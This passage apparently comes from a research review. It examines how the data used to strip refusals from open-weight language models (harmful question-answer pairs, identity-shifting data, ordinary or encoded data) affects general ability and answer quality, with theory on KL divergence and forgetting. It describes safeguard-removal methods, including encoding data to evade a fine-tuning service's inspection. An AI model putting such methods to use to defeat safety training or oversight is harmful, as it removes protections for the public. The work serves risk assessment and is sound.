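# How the composition of safety-removal training data affects the helpfulness a model retains

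## Refusal training, fine-tuning and how retained helpfulness is measured

Safety-removal fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model stop refusing requests its developer had trained it to refuse. It often takes little data, but it can make the model worse at mathematics or at following instructions, or lead it to answer the formerly refused requests vaguely and wrongly. Retained helpfulness is how much of the original model's usefulness survives. It depends partly on who wrote the answers in the training examples, whether those answers contain anything harmful, what ordinary material accompanies the examples, and how many examples there are.

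The question matters most for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, but a developer who releases the weights permanently gives up those options. Someone assessing a release therefore has to consider what the model could do without its refusals. If removing them reliably did severe damage to the model's abilities, refusals would offer some protection even against people able to remove them. If removal did no such damage, the assessor should treat the model as though it had never refused. Few developers publish the relevant tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026),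 in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release.

Open-weight models are also close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. In cybersecurity the lag was longer, at 6-7 months in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). These lags are for models as their developers released them. If removing refusals also reduces a model's ability, the model a misuser ends up with is further behind.

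### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. It is first trained on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including some that is dangerous. Developers then train it to act as an assistant and to decline certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes second, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones.

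Under OpenAI's older approach, the model judged the request and either complied fully or refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so a plainly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. A model trained this way may give a general, restricted answer where an older one would have refused. This complicates comparisons of a model before and after safety removal, because a count of refusals misses any change from a restricted answer to a full one.

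Supervised fine-tuning alone can produce refusals. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then refused more than 90% of harmful requests. The models also refused over 20% of harmless requests that merely sound harmful. This side effect can be far worse without ordinary examples. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports an experiment that trained six models only on refusals, about 700 examples at a time. They refused 93% to 100% of harmful requests and 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones, depending on the model and the category of harm. So even when the aim is to add refusals, the composition of the training data affects how many harmless requests a model refuses.

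### What supervised fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning works by lowering a number, the loss. For a single training example, the loss that Lu and colleagues define comes to

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(y_1 \mid x) - \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the target answer, with tokens y_1, …, y_n. Each p is the probability that the model, with its current weights, assigns to the correct next token given the prompt and the preceding answer tokens. The logarithms are natural. The loss for the whole training set, 𝒟, is the average over its examples. A token with a probability of 0.10 adds about 2.30 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.90 adds about 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which makes the target answers more probable after their prompts.

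Refusal training uses refusals as y, while the usual form of safety removal uses compliant answers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used essentially the same objective for safety removal. They wrote it as a search for the change in a safety-trained model's weights that makes the new answers most likely.

Training also changes the model's answers to prompts outside the training set. Lu and colleagues argue that training on one pair raises the probability of the same answer to another prompt roughly in proportion to how similar the model's internal representations of the two prompts are. (Their analysis covers only the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses.) They use this to explain why models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones. The same reasoning suggests why training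 on a few compliant answers can undo refusals in general. Qi and colleagues used only ten harmful examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model from 2023, respond to nearly any harmful instruction. Because the loss has no term for prompts outside 𝒟, it doesn't penalize damage to the model's mathematics or its knowledge of history. Training can therefore cause forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it is trained on something new.

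Studies also differ in which weights they train. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), which describes a later variant, a layer that would multiply its input v by a weight matrix W instead computes Wv + BAv. If W has k rows and d columns, then A has r rows and d columns, B has k rows and r columns, and r is much smaller than k or d. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an r of 10, LoRA trains 20,000 numbers instead of a million. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3. Because LoRA restricts the form of the change, a difference in damage between two studies cannot be attributed to their data if they also used different training methods.

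In refusal ablation, researchers look for a pattern in the model's internal activations that goes with refusing, and weaken it by editing either the activations or the weights. This approach is plausible because refusal may depend on a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusals, and none of them spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and allowing easy correction. Ablation is a useful comparison for studying training data because it involves no training on example answers, so the quality of such answers can't explain any ability the model loses.

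### The kinds of training data

The most direct training data for removing refusals is the harmful question-answer pair, which joins a harmful request to an answer that complies. Qi and colleagues used between 10 and 100 of these pairs. The data's provenance is the source of the answers, which may be a person, a weaker model, a stronger model or the model being trained. Provenance matters because training teaches the model to imitate everything in the answer, including its length, style and mistakes. The gap between the training answers and what the model would have written itself is called the distribution mismatch. The issue also arises in defensive work. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier studies took their training answers from other models, and instead has the model being trained write all of its own.

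Other training data contains nothing harmful. Identity-shifting data trains the model to adopt an obedient persona, and Qi and colleagues weakened refusals broadly with only ten hand-written examples. Ordinary instruction data, such as the public datasets Alpaca and Dolly, pairs everyday requests with useful answers. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on this data also weakened refusals, though less, even when users did not intend it to.

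Mixtures combine harmful and ordinary examples, either to preserve the model's earlier abilities (replay) or to hide a small share of harmful examples among many innocent ones (concealment). Encoded data also serves concealment, by disguising harmful content from a company that lets customers fine-tune its closed model and inspects the data they upload. People who have downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it without such inspection, so results on encoded data are mainly relevant to fine-tuning services.

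### General ability and answer quality

Retained helpfulness covers two quantities that studies often merge. General ability is performance on ordinary tasks that the model never refused. Answer quality is how correct and specific the model's answers are to requests it used to refuse. To see how the two can differ, suppose a developer trains a chat model to refuse all questions about home brewing, and two people then remove the refusals with different datasets.

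| Version of the model | Maths problems solved, of 100 | Brewing questions answered, of 100 | Brewing answers correct, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| After refusal training | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals removed with dataset A | 79 | 100 | 25 |
| Refusals removed with dataset B | 55 | 100 | 58 |

If dataset A contains short, careless answers about brewing, a model trained on it learns to answer brewing questions carelessly, but its mathematical ability hardly changes. Training on dataset B might instead disrupt the model's step-by-step reasoning without affecting its knowledge of brewing. Testing only mathematics would miss the damage to the first model, and counting only refusals would not distinguish the two models.

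The two quantities also need different baselines. General ability can be compared with the original model's, but answer quality needs to be compared with that of a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions without refusing, because the original refuses. Outside researchers seldom have such a model.

### What the benchmarks measure

Four common tests measure general ability. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions with four options in 57 subjects, from school level to professional. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options, so guessing scores about 10% instead of 25%. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems, graded by the final number. MT-Bench uses open-ended questions over two turns of conversation, and another model grades the replies from 1 to 10.

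No single test perfectly predicts results on the others. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which compares many ways to strip safeguards from open-weight models, uses MMLU-Pro to measure retained helpfulness. The justification is that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on each of four other tests (of conversation, mathematics, coding and instruction-following) fell as much in 79% to 89% of cases. This doesn't show how often mathematics or coding scores fall while MMLU-Pro scores hold steady. A lower MMLU-Pro score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge. One model in the study, altered to resist tampering, scored about 18%, compared with 45% for the unaltered version, and 8 of those 27 points came from failing to give answers in the requested format.

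StrongREJECT comes closest to answer quality. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it to test jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering. It has 313 requests that major developers forbid, and a grading model that scores each reply:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and these ratings are then rescaled to between 0 and 1. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63.

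An average of such scores mixes willingness with quality. A model that answers every request at 0.5 has the same average as one that answers half of them perfectly and refuses the rest. Distinguishing the two requires the separate parts of the score, but many studies report only the average.

A convincing answer can also be wrong. Under StrongREJECT's grading instructions, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the grader should choose the higher rating when in doubt. The method generally agrees well with human raters. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated graders on two sets of human-labelled replies, and StrongREJECT came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. These figures measure agreement on a yes-or-no verdict, with partial successes counted as successes. In the original validation, which used finer gradations,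 the grader's average error was 0.077 across all replies but 0.196 on those to which people had given any credit. Those are the replies that matter for answer quality, and an error of about a fifth of the scale could hide considerable damage.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to check correctness directly. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as GSM8K problems, then got past the refusals and marked the results. Their measure is the share of the baseline that disappears,

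$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

where BaseUtil is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy afterwards on the questions it does answer. In the brewing example, dataset A costs (60 − 25) / 60, or 58%, and dataset B costs 3%. The price of this precision is some artificiality, since a refusal to do arithmetic, taught for the occasion, may not sit in the model as a developer's own safety training does.

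The tax is a relative drop, but many other papers report drops in points. When Hossain and colleagues tuned full fine-tuning to produce the most harmful answers, with no limit on lost ability, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. That is a drop of 41 points, or 69% of the original score, and it leaves the model not far above guessing. Confusing the two measures is more of a problem for smaller losses. "A 10% drop" from 59% could mean a fall to 49% if it is measured in points, or to about 53% if it is relative. Even smaller losses may not be real, because Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, and a score near 59% on a sample of that size has a standard error of about two points.

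## Theory: why a small training set can damage unrelated abilities

Safety-removal fine-tuning can make a model worse at mathematics even when the training data contains none, because many of the weights it changes also affect mathematical ability. Refusal may depend on only a small part of the network, but fine-tuning changes whichever weights lower the loss, and most of those also affect other abilities.

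### How a narrow dataset changes shared weights

Each training step starts from a gradient, which records for every weight how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. The step then moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Let g_new be the gradient on the fine-tuning data, g_old the gradient for an older task such as arithmetic, and η the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. For a short step, the loss on the older task changes by about

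$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, (g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}})$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. When it is negative, a step that lowers the loss on the new task raises the loss on the old one. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_new = (3, 1), g_old = (−2, 1) and η = 0.01. The dot product is −5, so one step raises the old loss by about 0.05 while lowering the new loss by about 0.10.

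If the training data also included arithmetic problems, their gradients would start to correct any loss of arithmetic ability as soon as it appeared. A narrow dataset provides no such correction. Its examples also resemble one another, so their gradients tend to point the same way and the side effects accumulate.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses this idea to protect general ability while making a model safer. The method computes gradients on several small reference datasets, for skills such as reasoning and coding, and treats the directions they span as the model's general ability. A small weight update orthogonal to all of these directions should leave those skills intact. The method protects only skills that have a reference dataset. It also has to keep recomputing the directions, because they shift as the weights change.

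In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) use a simplified model to study what happens to behavior that the training data never covers. Their learner produces its old behavior with probability β and a new behavior otherwise. They give it perfect copies of both, so it only has to learn β. If the data shows only the new behavior, the loss above its minimum is log(1/(1 − β)). This is 0.69 when β is 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and 0 when β is 0, so training eliminates the old behavior. They call this mass forgetting and distinguish it from drift, in which the old behavior keeps its probability but becomes distorted.

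They describe the result as a caricature. Its learner has no prompts, which is an important omission for safety removal. A real model can distinguish a maths problem from a dangerous request, so it could in principle stop refusing dangerous requests without changing how it handles maths. Finding out how cleanly it does so requires experiments.

### KL divergence and the author's style

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If P and Q are the probabilities that two models assign to each possible answer y to the same prompt, then

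$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is an average over answers drawn from P. For each answer, we take the logarithm of its probability under P divided by its probability under Q. The average is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

KL divergence depends on the order in which the two models are compared. KL(new‖old) averages over the fine-tuned model's answers, so it is large when that model often writes things the original would rarely have written. KL(old‖new) averages over the original's answers, so it is large when the fine-tuned model rarely gives answers that the original often gave. Papers often call the two directions "forward" and "reverse", but they also use those words for comparisons between a model and its training data, so writing out the order is safer.

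*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning minimizes a KL divergence, since its loss equals KL(data‖model) plus a constant. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution over answers exactly matches that of the training data. At each position in an answer, the gradient on a token's score is the difference between the model's probability for that token and the target probability. For the correct token, the gradient has a size of 0.10 if the model already gave it a probability of 0.90, and 0.90 if the model gave it only 0.10.

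A distribution mismatch could cause forgetting through the later tokens of an answer. Lu and colleagues noted that the first token largely determines whether a model refuses. An answer may have hundreds more tokens, and if their style is unfamiliar to the model, training on them keeps changing the weights in ways that have little to do with compliance.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences for its tokens, so small differences add up. A 200-token answer at 0.02 nats per token has a total divergence of 4 nats, so per-token and per-answer figures are not comparable.

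The same paper uses KL to bound the damage to an old task. Its argument implies that if scores on the task run from 0 to 1, the average can fall by at most √(KL/2). At a KL of 0.02 nats, that is a drop of at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. The KL must also be measured on the old task's own prompts, and nobody can list all the old tasks for a general-purpose model.

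### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tried to explain why reinforcement learning, which is on-policy (the model learns from its own answers), seemed to do less damage than supervised fine-tuning. They proposed that the KL on the *new* task is enough to predict forgetting.

They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Because more training usually brings both more learning and more forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks,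 including MMLU and tests of coding and instruction-following.

Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only by eroding earlier abilities, most steeply in mathematics. DeepSeek R1 wrote the supervised answers for mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote those for science. The two methods therefore also differed in whether the model learned from its own answers or from those of other models.

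To look for a predictor of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues designed an experiment small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a simple network to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many solutions were equally good, just as a question can have many good answers. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

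In the digit experiments, the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old‖new), measured on the new task. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). KL(new‖old) was close behind at 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and measures of change in internal activations about 0.5. For the language models, the fit of KL(old‖new) was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. Summaries sometimes give only the 0.96 figure.

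Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends more on the predictions a network ends up making than on the method used to train it. In the first, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original network's own predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the second, a network trained to imitate one produced by reinforcement learning kept as much of its earlier ability as the network it imitated.

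The paper also tests which feature of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers behaved like full reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised training. This suggests that the important feature is training on the model's own answers. The paper supports this with a proof that on-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution with the smallest KL(new‖old) among those that always answer correctly. However, the proof assumes a well-behaved family of distributions that neural networks do not generally form, and it uses the opposite direction of KL from the one that best predicted forgetting.

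They give no mechanism linking drift on the new task to damage on old ones, but one measurement fits the gradient explanation. In the digit experiment, the training steps that produced the largest KL changes were also the most closely aligned with the direction that made the network worse at the clothing task.

### How well the finding has held up

Later work supports the general pattern more than the precise law. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on grade-school mathematics and found that safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL divergence from the original model grew. Both can therefore decline even when the training isn't meant to remove refusals. Larger models lost less in that study, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found much the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

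*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions lowered its average score on other tasks by 27.8 points with supervised training on a larger model's answers, and by 3.4 points with reinforcement learning. That average includes two safety tests, so some of the drop may reflect lost refusals rather than lost ability. A separate conversation test gives clearer evidence of lost ability, because the model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 23.5% after supervised training and rose slightly after reinforcement learning.

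The link with KL was much weaker here. The correlation between KL(old‖new) and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only 27% of the variation. KL also didn't consistently predict which of the two kinds of supervised data would cause more forgetting. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers to MMLU questions produced a smaller KL than training it on the larger model's answers (39 compared with 48), but the model's other scores fell further (34.6 points compared with 28.9). When the task was following instructions, those scores fell much less with the model's own answers (6.9 points compared with 26.2).

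Having the model write its own training answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting. One reason may be that answers collected at the start stop being typical of the model once training has changed it. Chen, Razin and colleagues found much less forgetting when the answers were updated as the model changed.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) present the most direct challenge in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, where they found that who wrote the training text made little difference to unrelated abilities. Comparisons of supervised and reinforcement learning change several things at once, so they isolated the effect of authorship. They trained a small model to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities on text written by either the teacher or the small model, and varied the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence separately. At the lower learning rate, average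 scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points with either kind of text. At the higher rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.

This is good evidence that the intensity of training can matter more than who wrote the training data. It is weaker evidence about safety removal, because the teacher belonged to the same model family as its student, so the mismatch may have been mild, and because the student was trained on the teacher's full range of probabilities at every token rather than on a single finished answer. Still, a ten-point difference between two datasets does not show that the data caused it unless the training settings were comparable.

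On-policy training can also cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that over long runs of reinforcement learning, a model's success rate on a single attempt can rise while the share of problems it solves at least once in 128 attempts falls substantially. The model becomes more reliable at some solutions but loses others, and a benchmark that allows only one attempt would not show the loss.

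### Separating compliance from style

Removing refusals moves a model away from the original whatever the training data, but how much further it moves depends on the answers in that data. KL divergence can separate these two changes because it splits exactly into a term for how often the model complies and terms for how it writes when it complies and when it doesn't. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove the general version of this split. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) uses the same split for right and wrong answers, though it assumes the link from KL to forgetting.

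Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, writing 90% of those responses in plain prose and 10% in ornate prose. Two fine-tuned versions of it each comply with 95% of the requests. One keeps the original balance of styles, while the other has learned from an author who prefers ornate prose and writes that way 90% of the time.

| | Original | Refusals removed, style kept | Refusals removed, style switched |
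|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Complies, plain style | 4.5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| Complies, ornate style | 0.5% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| KL(new‖old), nats | 0 | 2.65 | 4.32 |
| KL(old‖new), nats | 0 | 2.65 | 2.74 |

The change in compliance costs

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.65$$

and the change in style adds

$$0.95 \left( 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \right) \approx 1.67$$

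Removing the refusals accounts for 2.65 nats, and who wrote the answers accounts for 1.67. Real answers differ in far more than one respect, and the differences add up over hundreds of tokens, so the effect of who wrote them could easily be the larger of the two.

In the other direction, KL(old‖new), the style switch adds only 0.09 nats. This measure averages over the original model's answers, only 5% of which comply, so it gives almost no weight to how compliant answers are written. KL(old‖new) was the direction that best predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*, but on harmful requests it would barely depend on who wrote the training answers. This complicates applying the paper's finding to the removal of refusals, which the paper did not test.

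Ordinary requests may be more useful to examine. If the new style spreads to requests that both versions always answer, the change in style amounts to about 1.76 nats in either direction.

### Replay

Replay tries to limit forgetting by adding a second term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

L_new is the loss on the new examples, L_replay is the loss on earlier material, and λ sets the weight of L_replay. OpenAI used a similar term in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to counter drops in performance on standard language benchmarks. The replay term adds gradients that correct updates harmful to earlier abilities, which a narrow dataset does not provide.

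*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using replayed text to reduce forgetting. One trains the model to predict the text, as in ordinary training. The other penalizes KL divergence from the original model's predictions on that text. Both could nearly eliminate forgetting, and text generated by the model worked as well as its real training data. Most of these experiments used very small models.

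In their only test on a chat model, which had 1 billion parameters, they taught the model a hardware design language and replayed text from another developer's training data. The KL penalty still prevented nearly all the forgetting, but training the model to predict the replayed text in the ordinary way caused more forgetting than using no replay. They suggest this may have happened because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar distribution. If so, distribution mismatch can occur in the data meant to protect the model as well as in the data that removes refusals.

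Replay has other limits. Marek and colleagues found that small models trained on very large amounts of text had too little spare capacity to learn new material without overwriting old. A small amount of replay may also be too weak. In one deliberately harsh test, *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that it reduced a reasoning model's drop in score from 72.9 points to 39.6, which is still severe. *Replay on Demand* (2026) reports that a fixed amount reduced forgetting overall, but the kinds of text that suffered most without replay generally remained the worst affected. An average over several benchmarks could hide this unevenness.

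Replay has a more basic limit in safety removal. It preserves the original model's behavior, and the original model refused harmful requests, so replaying its responses to those requests would restore the refusals. Replay can therefore protect general ability, but it doesn't directly protect the quality of answers to formerly refused questions. It may help indirectly when those questions draw on knowledge that ordinary questions also use, but it can't make up for training answers that are vague or wrong.

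### Theorems about safety and capability

The main theoretical treatment from 2025, *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues), analyzes two ways to teach a safe model a new skill without making it unsafe. This is the opposite of the problem considered here.

The first adds a safety dataset to the training, which gives the same two-part loss as replay. They prove that the loss of safety shrinks as λ grows, and also as the added data comes to resemble the original safety data in both its prompts and its answers. The cost falls on the new skill, whose shortfall is at most

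$$\lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, \text{KL}(\hat{\mu}(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x))$$

The sum runs over prompts x that appear in both datasets. D̂(x) is how common the prompt is in the safety data, and the KL measures how much its answers in the safety data differ from those in the skill data. Suppose shared prompts make up a tenth of the safety data, the two sets of answers differ by 2 nats, and λ is 0.5. The shortfall is then at most 0.1 nats, and it would be zero if the datasets shared no prompts.

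The second approach keeps the weights within a distance ε of the original. The safety loss can then rise by at most ε times a constant that bounds how sharply it can change near the original weights. This protects the model without extra data but restricts what it can learn, and the experiments showed a larger shortfall in the new skill.

The proofs don't depend on which dataset is about safety, so they also apply when the new skill is compliance and the protected behavior is general ability. The experiments come close to this case. The researchers used Orca, a general instruction dataset with answers by GPT-4, as the stand-in for safety data and measured how well Llama 2 7B retained it. When they added a different dataset for protection, answers by GPT-4 worked better than an older OpenAI model's answers to the same prompts. The source of the answers had only a small effect, which was measured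 in loss rather than benchmark scores.

The results are upper bounds on the damage, so they don't show that any trade-off is unavoidable, despite the word "fundamental" in the title. The analysis of the first approach assumes that the model can match the desired answers for every prompt and that training finds the best solution. Such a model could change its answers to one set of prompts without affecting any others, so the analysis leaves out the interference between shared weights that makes forgetting a problem. The bound of zero for datasets with no prompts in common therefore applies to an ideal model and doesn't guarantee that a real model will keep its mathematical ability when refusals are removed.

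### What experiments can test

Neither the loss nor KL divergence includes a term for harmfulness. If drift explains the damage, harmless data that removes refusals should reduce general ability as much as harmful data that moves the model equally far.

The account also predicts that, for the same requests and number of examples, training on answers unlike the model's own will do more damage to general ability. Answer quality needn't follow the same pattern, because a much stronger author may write correct, specific answers in a style foreign to the model, and the model's own answers may be poor. An experiment on authorship therefore has to measure both general ability and answer quality. Results from Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the effect on general ability could disappear when training is gentle, so the experiment also has to hold the training settings fixed or vary them in the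 same way for every author.

Training on more examples should usually move the model further from the original and damage its abilities more, although the same number of examples could have very different effects depending on who or what wrote them and on the learning rate. KL divergence from the original model may predict the loss of ability more accurately than the number of examples does. Reward-based removal should keep the model closer to the original than training it to imitate answers from another source, at least over short runs. Adding ordinary data should preserve the abilities that data exercises, but it should do little to improve vague or incorrect answers to requests the model used to refuse.

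## Before-and-after reports that helpfulness was preserved

In October 2023, two studies reported that removing refusals from chat models caused almost no loss of helpfulness. Each group trained models on harmful question-answer pairs and compared their benchmark scores before and after training. Refusals nearly vanished, and average scores changed by a point or less for almost every model.

These results are hard to dismiss because they held across a range of conditions. The models came from several developers and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. One group trained all the weights on 100 examples, and the other used LoRA on about 5,000. If refusal depends on a small part of the network, training may switch it off before disturbing much else, which would plausibly explain the results. Anyone who wants an unrestricted model needs only one method that works, so for someone assessing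 a release, a single well-documented success counts for more than many clumsy attempts that failed.

### Shadow Alignment

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organizations. These were two sizes each of Llama 2, Baichuan 2 and Vicuna, plus Falcon-7B and InternLM-7B. They trained every model on the same 100 harmful questions, with answers written by an older OpenAI model. They then asked 200 new questions from three categories of harm that were not in the training data. The original models gave forbidden answers to 0–25.5% of these questions, and the fine-tuned models to 98–99.5%.

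The retrained models dropped their stock apologies and also gave harmful answers. Two raters judged 94% of the larger Llama model's answers to be very or extremely harmful, but harm ratings are only weak evidence of answer quality.

Yang and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult reasoning tasks), TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages), BoolQ (yes-or-no reading comprehension) and PIQA (common sense about physical objects). The average across these six benchmarks went from 55.8 to 55.1 for Llama-2-13B-Chat and from 47.2 to 47.3 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The largest drop for any of the eight models was one point.

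They also tested how well the models followed ordinary instructions, using 780 prompts from four public collections. A reward model, trained to predict human judgments, scored the replies, and GPT-4 compared the original model's replies with the retrained model's. On one of the collections, GPT-4 agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time. Neither method showed an obvious difference between the original and retrained models. This evidence is useful because it covers whole written replies, which several of the benchmarks do not. But the chart has no error bars, so there could still be a modest loss, and scores on a test of truthfulness declined as the researchers added training examples.

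### The scores task by task

The averages look much steadier than the scores behind them. The table gives the change in points for six of the models. (The two Vicuna models showed no large swings.)

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDiQA | BoolQ | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.4 | +4.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | −0.1 | −2.5 | −1.1 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +1.0 | −0.7 |
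| Falcon-7B | +0.3 | +0.9 | −6.4 | +4.8 | −0.1 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| InternLM-7B | −0.2 | −0.5 | +5.5 | +5.3 | +5.3 | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.2 | −0.8 | +7.9 | −4.7 | +0.1 | −6.3 | −0.7 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | −0.2 | −3.0 | +8.3 | −3.1 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.7 |

(The last column averages the six changes. For Baichuan 2 13B, the paper's printed averages give a rise of only 0.4, which doesn't quite match its own task scores.)

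Averaging over six tasks divides any single change by six, and changes in opposite directions cancel. Baichuan 2 7B's average fell by only 0.7 points, but its individual task scores changed by an average of 3.3 points, up or down. Its PIQA score fell from 74.1 to 67.8. Guessing scores 50 on that test, so the model lost about a quarter of its margin over chance. A rise from 35.7 to 43.6 on BIG-Bench Hard offset this loss in the average. Falcon-7B's average rose even though its BIG-Bench Hard score fell by nearly a quarter, from 27.2 to 20.8.

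The type of test seems to matter too. MMLU, BoolQ and PIQA are scored only by which of the supplied answers the model rates most probable, while the other three require it to write an answer. Nine of the table's 13 changes of at least three points are on these written-answer tests. Their scores can change because the model has become better or worse at the task, or because it has started laying out its answers differently.

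Mathematics scores changed most consistently, with GSM8K scores falling in seven of the eight models, by no more than three points each. The exception, Falcon-7B, had solved under 4% of the problems to begin with, so its score could hardly fall. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least seven of the eight scores would fall about 3.5% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because there were six tasks, and the chance of seeing such a pattern in at least one of them is nearer one in five. Still, Shenfeld and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning reduced mathematics performance most steeply, so the pattern is worth checking against later studies.

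### How much of this is noise

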